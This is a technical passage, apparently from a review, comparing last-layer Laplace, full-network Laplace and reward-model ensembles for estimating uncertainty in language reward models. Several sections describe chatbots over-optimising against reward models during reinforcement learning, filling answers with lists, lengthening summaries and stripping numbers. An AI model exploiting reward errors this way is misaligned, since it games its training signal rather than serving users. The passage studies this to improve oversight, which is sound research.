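The example depends on the training data containing no information about b. If the data had included 1,000 comparisons between answers that differed only in whether they kept a trivial secret, such as what is for dinner, and annotators had split evenly, the fitted b would still be about 0. But each comparison would add 0.25 × 0.62 ≈ 0.15 to the curvature along b. The contribution of b to the variance would fall from 0.62 to about 0.004, and the error bar would fall to 0.06.

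The next question might be about a medical diagnosis, where secrecy matters a great deal. The toy model cannot distinguish this case from the dinner. A real network reads the text and might tell them apart, but if both kinds of secret affect the score through the same well-tested weights, the full calculation will assign low uncertainty to both.

The size of the extra uncertainty is also partly arbitrary. The 0.62 comes entirely from the prior, so with λ = 100 it would be 0.006. No training comparison could show which value of λ is right for b. Choosing λ is even harder for a pretrained backbone, because a huge amount of text shaped its weights but H includes only the comparisons.

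Finally, a straight line approximates a network well only near its trained weights. If x₂ were 10, the formula would give an error bar of 7.9, although the score must stay between −1 and 1 while w is 1. In ReLU networks, the error bar can instead be too small. When a negative sum switches a ReLU unit off, small changes to its incoming weights leave it off, so the gradient for those weights is zero. If a backbone could represent secrecy only through a unit that training has switched off, the full calculation would miss secrecy just as the last-layer one does.

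### Making it affordable for a language model

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem by using LoRA, a common way to fine-tune such models with less memory and compute. LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction BA, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536 new weights.

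Their method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the linearised calculation to the adapters. In LlaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, the adapters had about 6 million weights, still too many for an exact curvature matrix, so the researchers used a Kronecker-factored approximation and compressed its larger factors. They fine-tuned the model on six sets of common-sense questions, most with fewer than 10,000 training examples, and computed error bars twice, once using all the adapters and once using only the output layer's adapter. They chose the version with all the adapters as their method and reported dramatic improvements in calibration on the six tasks and on questions from other distributions.

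Calibration depends heavily on the overall width of the error bars, and including more weights widens them, so better calibration doesn't show that the extra uncertainty falls on the right questions. Laplace-LoRA also keeps the pretrained weights W₀ fixed, so it covers uncertainty about what fine-tuning changed but not about the features learned in pretraining. Later work applied the method to reward models.

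### The theoretical case for the last layer

The strongest evidence that the last layer is enough comes from *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, which compares the two linearised models in theory and in experiments. The theory describes each model by its kernel, a function that measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together under the model. The last-layer kernel, z·z′, is the conjugate kernel. The full-network kernel, g·g′, is the neural tangent kernel, which equals the conjugate kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers.

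The paper judges a kernel by its Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the training labels before seeing them. Lower is better. If K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of n training inputs, y the labels and τ the variance of the label noise, then

F = (λ/2) yᵀ(K + λτI)⁻¹y + ½ log det(K + λτI) − (n/2) log(λ/2π)

The first term is small when the kernel makes the observed labels plausible. The second penalises a kernel that spreads its probability over too many possible labels.

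The researchers calculated the limit of F/n for randomly initialised networks as the amount of data and the width of every layer grow in proportion. With a suitable λ, both kernels reach the lowest possible value when the layer width is much larger than the number of data points. When the number of data points is much larger than the width, only the neural tangent kernel can reach it, and the conjugate kernel's free energy goes to infinity as the noise vanishes. This second case is common in practice. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 features in its last layer, while the ImageNet collection has 1.28 million training images, about 626 for every feature.

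The paper attributes the exception to random initialisation, because it disappeared when the researchers trained small networks. After training, the conjugate kernel had the lower free energy on synthetic data, two image datasets and several tabular datasets.

That result is weaker evidence than it appears. In these experiments the trained network supplies the model's average prediction, so once the network fits the labels, the first term is close to zero and mainly the determinant remains. The neural tangent kernel's matrix is the conjugate (last-layer) kernel's matrix plus another that can only increase the determinant. When both models use the same λ and τ, as they did in most of these tests, the conjugate kernel will therefore score better, however good its error bars are elsewhere.

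The theorem also assumes that the labels are random numbers unrelated to the inputs. A model that treats them as independent noise has the lowest possible free energy, about 1.42 per label, so the theorem doesn't show whether the features capture the right distinctions.

A more general limitation is that free energy depends only on the training inputs. In the tanh model, the gradient with respect to b is zero at every training input, so F is the same whether or not the model treats b as uncertain. Yet treating b as uncertain raises the error bar on the new answer from near zero to 0.79.

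### Equal results in the experiments

The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers made several copies of the linearised model, usually ten, gave each slightly different random weights, and trained them to match the same targets, which for images were the trained network's own outputs. They counted a new input as uncertain if the copies still disagreed on it. They varied only the head's weights in the last-layer version and all the weights in the full version.

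The last-layer version assigned higher probability to the test data on seven of nine standard regression datasets, though many of the differences were small. The researchers had first adjusted the overall size of each method's variance on validation data, so a last-layer method that underestimated uncertainty by the same factor everywhere would not have scored worse for it.

With images, they tested how well the variance of the predicted probability separated correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The AUROCs below are for their larger networks:

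| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Last layer | Whole network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.838 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| ImageNet | Plants from iNaturalist | 0.773 | 0.796 | not run |

The full version did better in six of the eight combinations of network and dataset, and its average lead across all eight was 1.2 per cent. The last-layer version was better at detecting the network's own mistakes on familiar images, by an average of 1.1 per cent, mostly because of CIFAR-100. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered at least as much as the choice of layers. When the researchers used mutual information, another measure of how much the copies disagree, the full version scored higher on CIFAR-100 (0.887 to 0.878) and the last-layer version scored higher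 on ImageNet (0.918 to 0.895).

The difference in running time was much clearer. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version took 34 seconds, the full version over seven minutes and the ensemble almost 48 hours.

The one language task used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, which the researchers fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They tested whether uncertainty separated the model's correct answers from its mistakes. Over five runs, the full version had an AUROC of 0.842 ± 0.015 and the last-layer version 0.823 ± 0.025. The last-layer version took about a tenth of the time, 0.26 hours instead of 2.55, and less than a third of the memory. The difference in AUROC is within the noise, but five runs are too few to rule out an advantage of 0.04 for the full version. All the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so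 the experiment didn't test either version on unfamiliar text.

### Are the features certain, or do both methods miss the doubt?

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* concludes that epistemic uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features rather than in the features themselves. If that were true of value models, last-layer error bars would miss very little.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that linearising the earlier layers around one trained network adds little on these tasks. One explanation is that the features really are certain. Another is that different training runs would have produced quite different features, but small movements around a single solution don't reveal this. Both methods would then miss the same uncertainty and score similarly. The paper rates ensembles as the strongest method on images overall, which fits the second explanation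 better, although the advantage was often small. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise attribute the best uncertainty estimates to methods that explore several separate solutions, whereas full-network Laplace explores only one.

The image tests also make the two methods' error bars look more alike than they are. For a choice between two options, the spread of the predicted probability p is roughly p(1 − p)·u, so the same u gives a spread about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. Both methods take p from the same trained network. If that network is less confident on unfamiliar images, both methods detect them more easily, whatever their values of u. A harder test would use unfamiliar inputs on which the network is confident, because only a difference in u could help detect those. The secret in the tanh model is one such input, since the network treats it exactly like a familiar question.

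### Contrary claims and results

Other researchers claim that last-layer methods do underestimate uncertainty. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show this in a one-dimensional regression, where the full kernel gives visibly wider error bars than the last layer. Their correction adds an estimate of the earlier layers' contribution to the head's prior, and their larger experiments compare a plain last layer with the corrected one. After training on red wines, the corrected method distinguished white wines from red with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.88 for the plain version. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor couldn't have produced this improvement, because AUROC depends only on the ranking.

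They also tested decisions in the wheel bandit, a simulated game where one action gives a high reward only in a small region. A player who is too sure of its estimates never discovers that reward. In the hardest version, the plain last layer lost 55.8 per cent as much reward as random play did, while the corrected one lost 21.8 per cent. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100.

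These results show that a plain last layer can perform badly, but they do not show that fixing the problem requires going beyond the last layer. A variational Bayesian last layer, trained together with its features, did almost as well as the correction, scoring 0.95 on the wines and 24.4 per cent in the hardest version of the game. None of these experiments tested inputs with identical last-layer features, which the correction cannot tell apart.

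How the features are trained may therefore matter more than how many layers the Laplace approximation covers. In *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, Fiedler and Lucia (2023) trained the features by maximising the marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the free energy. In a simulation, their model assigned higher probability to test data than both a Bayesian head on fixed features and a network in which every weight was uncertain. The latter network used variational inference rather than a Laplace approximation, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty in the earlier weights is useless.

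The same training objective can also make the problem worse. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* reports that Watson and colleagues, in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks* (2021), argued that the features of such models can overfit, which limits their uncertainty estimates, and proposed an augmented marginal likelihood as a remedy. A determinant term in the formula that Fiedler and Lucia minimise could cause this, since it resembles the one that van Amersfoort and colleagues linked to feature collapse. Fiedler and Lucia handle inputs beyond the training data separately, by tuning a single number on additional validation data. This requires validation examples roughly like those inputs, which are hard to obtain for moral questions that nobody has anticipated.

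Another approach is to make only some weights uncertain, not necessarily those of the last layer. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, describe restricting Bayesian methods to a subset of the weights as common practice, and use last-layer Laplace to detect poor generated images. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) found no systematic benefit from making every weight random, and proved that a network with only a few random weights can represent essentially any distribution over its outputs. This proof does not support last-layer methods, because a Gaussian over a linear head can produce only a Gaussian over the score. The proof must therefore rely on later layers that reshape the randomness.

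In *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) tested four ways of generating varied weights, none of them Laplace, and applied each to the last layer alone and to the whole network. They concluded roughly that last-layer methods perform comparably to full Bayesian networks, and *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* cites them for this. However, their results differ between datasets, so the evidence is more mixed than later citations suggest.

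Their main measure was the error rate among the images a classifier answers, averaged over every possible threshold for declining to answer. The table gives this measure relative to the plain network, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. It also gives the AUROC for recognising images from classes left out of training. Each range covers the four methods.

| Dataset | Relative error, last layer | Relative error, whole network | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, whole network |
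|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.44–0.52 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.885–0.918 | 0.909–0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98–0.99 | 1.00–1.12 | 0.790–0.794 | 0.790–0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98–0.99 | 1.04–1.18 | 0.717–0.728 | 0.713–0.736 |

On MNIST, all four methods did better on both measures with the whole network. On the two CIFAR datasets, the last-layer versions had lower error, mainly because they hardly changed the plain network's ranking, while the whole-network versions made it worse. For the left-out classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, neither version improved much on the plain network, which had AUROCs of 0.789 and 0.715. However, for the method based on ordinary gradient descent, the whole-network version was better calibrated on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.096 compared with 0.18 for the last-layer version. All the figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

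Brosse and colleagues suggest MNIST is easy enough that many sets of features can solve it, so whole-network methods can move between them and capture real uncertainty about the features. On harder tasks, they think, training ends in a narrow solution, and changing the earlier weights mostly damages good features. This conjecture would explain why uncertainty in the earlier layers helped on one dataset and hurt on the others. Every method started from the same trained network, so these experiments would probably have missed any good alternative features far from that solution.

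## Do ensembles detect more, and does it matter where their members differ?

An ensemble can include quite different solutions, whereas Laplace methods explore the surroundings of one trained network. How much the solutions differ depends on how much training the ensemble's members share. The members of a reward-model ensemble may be separate heads on one backbone, separate low-rank adapters, whole networks fine-tuned separately, or networks pretrained separately. The standard deviation of the members' scores serves as the error bar.

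### What each kind of ensemble can sample

Applying the law of total variance twice, once over pretrained models P and once over the feature maps φ that fine-tuning produces from each of them, splits the uncertainty about a score into three terms:

Var(r) = E[Var(r | φ)] + E[Var(E[r | φ] | P)] + Var(E[r | P])

The three terms measure uncertainty about the head once the features are fixed, about how fine-tuning changes a given pretrained model's features, and about which pretrained model to start from. Suppose they are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20 for the question about the sister and the secret.

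| Where the members diverge | Terms the ensemble can sample | Standard deviation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Heads only | Head | 0.10 |
| Low-rank adapters | Head and part of fine-tuning | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Whole network, fine-tuned from one pretrained model | Head and fine-tuning | 0.22 |
| Separate pretraining | All three | 0.50 |

Real ensembles can fall short of these figures. Weight decay gives a linear head on frozen features a single best setting, so heads that start from different random weights all end up making the same predictions. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on its own random sample of the comparisons, produces some disagreement, but only about features that the comparisons tested. In the toy model with 100 comparisons about feelings and none about secrets, weight decay pulls every head's weight on secrets to zero. The bootstrapped heads therefore all give the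 same score to an answer with features (0, 1), whereas last-layer Laplace gives that score an error bar of 1. One remedy is to pull each head towards its own random starting weights instead of towards zero.

Fine-tuning a whole network can leave the same gap. In the earlier tanh model, r = w·tanh(a·x₁ + b·x₂), pretraining might set b, the weight on secrecy, to 0.5. If no comparison involves a secret, the gradient for b is zero throughout fine-tuning, so without weight decay b stays at 0.5 in every ensemble member. Another pretraining run might have produced b = −0.3. With a = w = 1, the answer x = (0.5, 1) scores 0.76 in the first model and 0.20 in the second. No ensemble built on the first pretrained model would reveal this difference.

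### Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times

Ensembles had a good record before researchers tried them on language reward models. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared how well different uncertainty estimates held up as test data became less like the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five members were enough. The study also tested dropout, which switches off random units to produce varied predictions. On shifted data, dropout produced less uncertain predictions when applied only to the last layer than when applied throughout the network. The ensembles, however, consisted of networks trained from scratch.

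Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles of reward models that judge summaries of Reddit posts. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuned every layer of each copy on its own random half of the comparisons between summaries. Their main model had 417 million weights.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement between its members was of little use. In a test of active learning, each method chose 4,096 comparisons for annotators to label next, taking the most promising of 16 random candidates each time. Choosing the comparisons on which the members disagreed most was not significantly better than choosing at random.

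That failure might have come from the selection rule rather than the uncertainty estimates, so Gleave and Irving also tested the estimates directly. They trained a model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew labels from them to train a new ensemble. This let them compare the ensemble's error on each pair with its members' disagreement. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if disagreement and error ranked the pairs identically, was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than 13 per cent of the variance in error. Because the stand-in for the truth was itself a trained model, the test could not detect mistakes that this model shared with the ensemble.

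Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, but they did not test this against separately pretrained models. They acknowledged that random selection may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as judging summaries. They also speculated that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough, since the correlation rose with ensemble size. Adding members would make estimates of the head and fine-tuning terms more precise, but it could not recover the pretraining term.

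### Separate pretraining reveals more disagreement

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues made the missing comparison a year later in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights), changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), judging replies from a helpful assistant, and judging whether a summary is faithful to a news article.

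The 25 models performed almost equally well on familiar data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on TL;DR was 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged when the researchers used them to select answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The larger n is, the greater the chance that the chosen answer scored highest because of an error in the reward model.

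With the largest reward models, an unselected summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model that picked it, 2.63 under models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 2.35 under models from other pretraining runs. The first score therefore appears 0.25 too high when checked against models with the same pretraining, and 0.53 too high when checked against models with different pretraining. Two models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases if they shared a pretraining run and in 26 per cent if they did not.

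Raw scores aren't directly comparable across models, because Bradley–Terry training depends only on score differences. One member might add 3 points to both answers to a question, which would raise the standard deviation of each answer's score across the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small multiple of (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the training loss, which keeps the two answers' scores, r⁺ and r⁻, centred on zero.

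They also built ensembles of five reward models and averaged the members' scores. For TL;DR, the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the summary selected as the best of 64 to an unselected one.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million weights | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
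| 3 billion weights | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The order is the same at every size, but these win rates measure the quality of the selected answers, which averaging can improve even if disagreement is a poor guide to error. Penalising disagreement, by subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average, changed the pretraining ensemble's win rate from 90.0 to 89.5 per cent at the largest size and from 72.1 to 73.1 per cent at the smallest, so most of the benefit came from averaging out individual mistakes. A single model with 3 billion weights did as well as five separately pretrained models with 770 million each.

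The judge, a larger reward model, was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models on both TL;DR and the assistant task. Separately pretrained ensembles still did significantly better than separately fine-tuned ones on TL;DR, but not on the assistant task.

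Reinforcement learning moves a chatbot's answers further from the training data than best-of-n selection does. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for departing from the original chatbot. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues found that weakening the penalty eventually made the answers worse. Between the best setting and the weakest penalty, the average score from the larger judge fell from 1.43 to −0.35 for single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for fine-tuning ensembles, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 for pretraining ensembles.

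### Errors that every member shared

Even separately pretrained models shared errors. In the assistant data, about 8 per cent of answers contained lists, and lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. After reinforcement learning against the pretraining ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists. The same happened when the researchers trained against three of the five members individually.

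The other tasks had similar problems. Training on TL;DR roughly doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text they copied from the original post. Training for faithfulness made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a vague summary contains little that could be false. On that task, pretraining ensembles had almost no advantage over fine-tuning ensembles.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They also criticise methods that calculate an uncertainty set from the preference data, because such a set reflects the limited number of comparisons but not uncertainty about the representations from pretraining. The same criticism applies to last-layer approximations.

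### Looking for diversity at lower cost

Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared two cheaper kinds of ensemble, one with separate last layers on a shared backbone and one with separate LoRA adapters, the small trainable corrections that Laplace-LoRA also uses. Both led to better answers than a single reward model did, and the adapter ensembles generally did better than the last-layer ensembles. As with the T5 win rates, better answers don't show that the members disagreed where they were wrong.

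Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found ordinary adapter ensembles too homogeneous and added a training term that pushes the adapters apart. Each adapter is a product BA, and they stacked the A matrices of all five members into one matrix and rewarded a high value of

‖A‖∗ / ‖A‖_F

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The ratio is 1 if two members both have the A matrix (1, 0), and 1.41 if one has (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). The term therefore favours adapters that respond to different directions in the network's hidden features.

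The effect on accuracy was modest. On Llama2-7B, a single fully fine-tuned reward model predicted 68.5 per cent of preferences correctly, an ordinary adapter ensemble 71.0 per cent, and the diversified ensemble 72.0 per cent. On a much smaller model, the two ensembles had the same accuracy.

How uncertainty changed during reinforcement learning is more relevant. With ordinary adapters, it rose quickly at first, so it later distinguished poorly between good answers and those of an over-optimised chatbot. With diversified adapters, it rose gradually as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. Training on the average score still led to over-optimisation, but subtracting an uncertainty penalty eliminated it on the summarisation task. Disagreement was more useful here than in the best-of-n experiments with T5. However, Zhai and colleagues measured success on summarisation with a larger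 reward model that had also supplied the training labels, so their result does not cover errors in those labels.

Adapters with different weights can also produce the same judgements. If one adapter responds to polite phrasing and another to long answers, and polite answers are nearly always long, the ratio will be high even though the two members give almost the same scores. Like Laplace-LoRA, the method leaves out the pretraining term.

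### Recent results from robots and images

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) directly compared a small ensemble with last-layer Laplace in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They used SmolVLA, a robotics model with 550 million weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For the ensemble, they fine-tuned two copies from one checkpoint and measured how much the copies disagreed while generating a movement. For the Laplace version, they replaced the second copy with one whose last layer they drew from a Laplace posterior.

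Over the first five rounds of training, disagreement between the two fine-tuned copies tracked success rates on a set of simulated household tasks much better than the Laplace approximation did. Fine-tuning a second copy took 30 minutes, while fitting the Laplace approximation took about five hours. But the approximation was diagonal, which means it ignored correlations between weights, so a better last-layer posterior might have tracked success rates better.

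In another experiment, they varied the location of the uncertainty more directly by adding random noise to the first copy's weights instead of training a second copy. They used the resulting disagreement to predict when a real robot would fail. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. Noise in the module that generates movements gave at most 0.62. Noise in both that module and the vision-language backbone gave 0.68, and a separately fine-tuned copy gave 0.70 under the same conditions. The movement module has 97 million weights, far more than a last layer, but varying it alone still missed failures that varying both parts helped to detect.

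The robot results also suggest that disagreement can be useful even when ensemble members share pretraining. For SmolVLA, Römer and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.71 between uncertainty and failure, about twice the best figure that Gleave and Irving obtained. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the robot figure compares averages over whole tasks, which removes much of the noise, while Gleave and Irving's compares individual pairs of summaries.

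The software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 23 methods. The table shows its AUROCs for image classifiers on near and far OOD detection.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
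| Laplace | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The credal wrapper is an ensemble that represents uncertainty as a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single average. It came first or nearly first in every column, so how an ensemble measures disagreement among its members matters as well as how it produces that disagreement. The variational Bayesian last layer did worse than the plain network throughout.

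The ordinary ensemble was clearly better than Laplace on CIFAR-10, where the researchers trained every network from scratch. On ImageNet, where every network started from the same trained weights, the advantage disappeared. The shared starting point may have caused this by limiting the ensemble's diversity, but the two tests also used different datasets and architectures.

When Hofman and colleagues let each method decline to classify the CIFAR-10 images it was least sure of, the sub-ensemble, whose members share part of the network, scored 0.994, close to the full ensemble's 0.997. But disagreement among its members distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones no better than chance. The researchers count it among the methods whose members rarely disagree.

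### When separate heads can be enough

Heads on a shared backbone can disagree usefully if its features already represent the different values that could explain the training data. Suppose again that the preferred answer in every training pair was both more honest and more polite. One head could rely entirely on honesty and another entirely on politeness, and both would fit the comparisons perfectly. Ordinary training doesn't push heads towards this difference, because weight decay favours splitting the credit equally between the two features in each head.

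Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis that looks for such heads deliberately. It trains several heads to fit the labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled data as independent as possible. The measure of dependence is mutual information:

I(f₁; f₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) log [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))]

Here p(y₁, y₂) is how often the first head predicts y₁ while the second predicts y₂. The mutual information is zero if the two heads' predictions are independent, and log 2, or about 0.69, if both heads confidently accept the same half of the answers and reject the other half. A developer can then collect a few labels for cases where the heads disagree and keep the head that predicts those labels best.

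This requires the developer to have unlabelled examples of the new kind of situation, with answers that are honest or polite but not both, such as honest but rude ones. If every unlabelled answer has both qualities or neither, the heads can become independent only by making arbitrary predictions. If the backbone does not represent honesty, no head can use honesty to make its predictions.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) suggests that trained features often contain the right alternative. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, shows water birds mostly in front of water and land birds mostly in front of land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the trained features and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset without this correlation, which raised accuracy on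 the worst combination of bird and background from about 75 to 93 per cent. The features must therefore have contained usable information about the birds, although the original last layer had relied heavily on the background.

Later work qualified this conclusion. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that feature quality depended strongly on the network's architecture and pretraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

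Retraining the last layer also differs from estimating its uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues knew which correlation they wanted to break and had labelled data in which it did not hold. A developer using last-layer Laplace hopes to learn from the error bar alone that such a correlation exists. As with the honest but rude answer, that works only if the backbone represents both alternatives.

### How much is agreement worth?

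Suppose five reward models score two answers to an unfamiliar question, and each scores the better answer higher with probability 0.7. If their errors are independent, all five score the better answer higher with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168 and the worse one higher with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.00243. When they all agree, the odds that they are right are about 69 to 1. If the five always rank the answers the same way, their agreement adds no information, and the odds are only 7 to 3.

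Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. Suppose that on half of such questions a shared feature determines all five choices, and on the other half the errors are independent. All five then prefer the better answer with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.168 ≈ 0.434 and the worse one with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.002 ≈ 0.151. When all five agree, the odds that they are right are 2.9 to 1, only slightly better than for a single model. Adding more members would not help much, because nearly all unanimous errors come from the shared feature.

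Reward models can share such a feature because they have the same architecture, pretraining corpus or human comparisons. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles had all three in common, though they differed in their starting weights and samples of text. If annotators preferred confident answers whether or not they were true, every member would learn that preference. Models from different families have less in common, but they too will agree on a mistake in the comparisons.

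Agreement among an ensemble's members is even weaker evidence that a score is correct when a chatbot is trained to maximise that score. Suppose one of five members overrates an answer by 4 points and the other four score it correctly. The average is 0.8 too high and the standard deviation is 1.6, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves the score 0.8 below the answer's true value. If all five members overrate another answer by 0.8, the average is the same amount too high, but the standard deviation is zero, so the penalty doesn't correct it. A chatbot trained on the penalised score would learn to avoid the first answer and keep giving the second.

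## How do reward models with a frozen backbone compare with ones that train their features?

Reward models that train their features should have an advantage over ones with frozen features if every head on a shared backbone can inherit the same mistake. *RewardUQ*, the most direct test of this, found that the advantage depends on the backbone. Frozen features did worse when they came from a general language model, but the simplest frozen method did best in most settings when the backbone had already been trained to judge answers.

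### Four methods and two families of backbone

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to put an error bar on a score.

| Method | Features | Source of the error bar | Largest backbone (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Frozen | Last-layer Laplace on one linear head | 32 billion |
| Head ensemble | Frozen | Disagreement among 20 small two-layer heads | 32 billion |
| Dropout | Trained | Random units switched off just before the last layer | 4 billion |
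| Adapter ensemble | Trained | Disagreement among eight LoRA adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much this training raised the answer's probability. It repeats the scoring with 20 different random sets of units switched off, and the standard deviation of the 20 scores is the error bar.

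This method trains its features but treats them as certain afterwards, so it is still a last-layer approximation. Only the adapter ensemble includes any uncertainty about the features. *RewardUQ* therefore mainly tests whether to train the features, not whether to treat them as uncertain.

The researchers trained each method on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They used backbones from Qwen 3, a general-purpose family of language models, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion weights that its developers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers then tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

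### How the ranking score works

Each answer gets an interval r ± βu, and a prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Let a be the model's accuracy, CT the share of all pairs on which it is confident and right, and CF the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

CT / (a + α(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + αa)

With α = 0, this is the proportion of right predictions that are confident minus the proportion of wrong predictions that are confident, so overall accuracy doesn't matter. With α = 1, it is just CT − CF. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2. Four invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs, show how the score behaves:

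| Model | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error bars | 800 | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Useful error bars | 800 | 600 | 60 | 0.55 |
| Very wide error bars | 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.37 |
| More accurate, no error bars | 900 | 900 | 100 | 0.62 |

The most accurate model gets the highest ranking score even though it has no error bars, so a better backbone could raise that score through accuracy alone.

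*RewardUQ* only partly guards against this. When it chose each method's settings, it required an ECE of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01. The bound error measures how far observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. If a model's error bars have zero width, the bound error is half the ECE, so such a model would pass both tests with an ECE of 0.02.

Comparing separate intervals also makes some predictions look less confident than they are. In the earlier toy model, two answers to the sister's question each had an error bar of about 1.0, but the error bar on their difference was only 0.10 because the doubt about secrecy cancelled. *RewardUQ* uses a β of 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. With that value, the two answers' intervals would overlap unless their scores differed by more than about 1.0.

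### The result depends on the backbone

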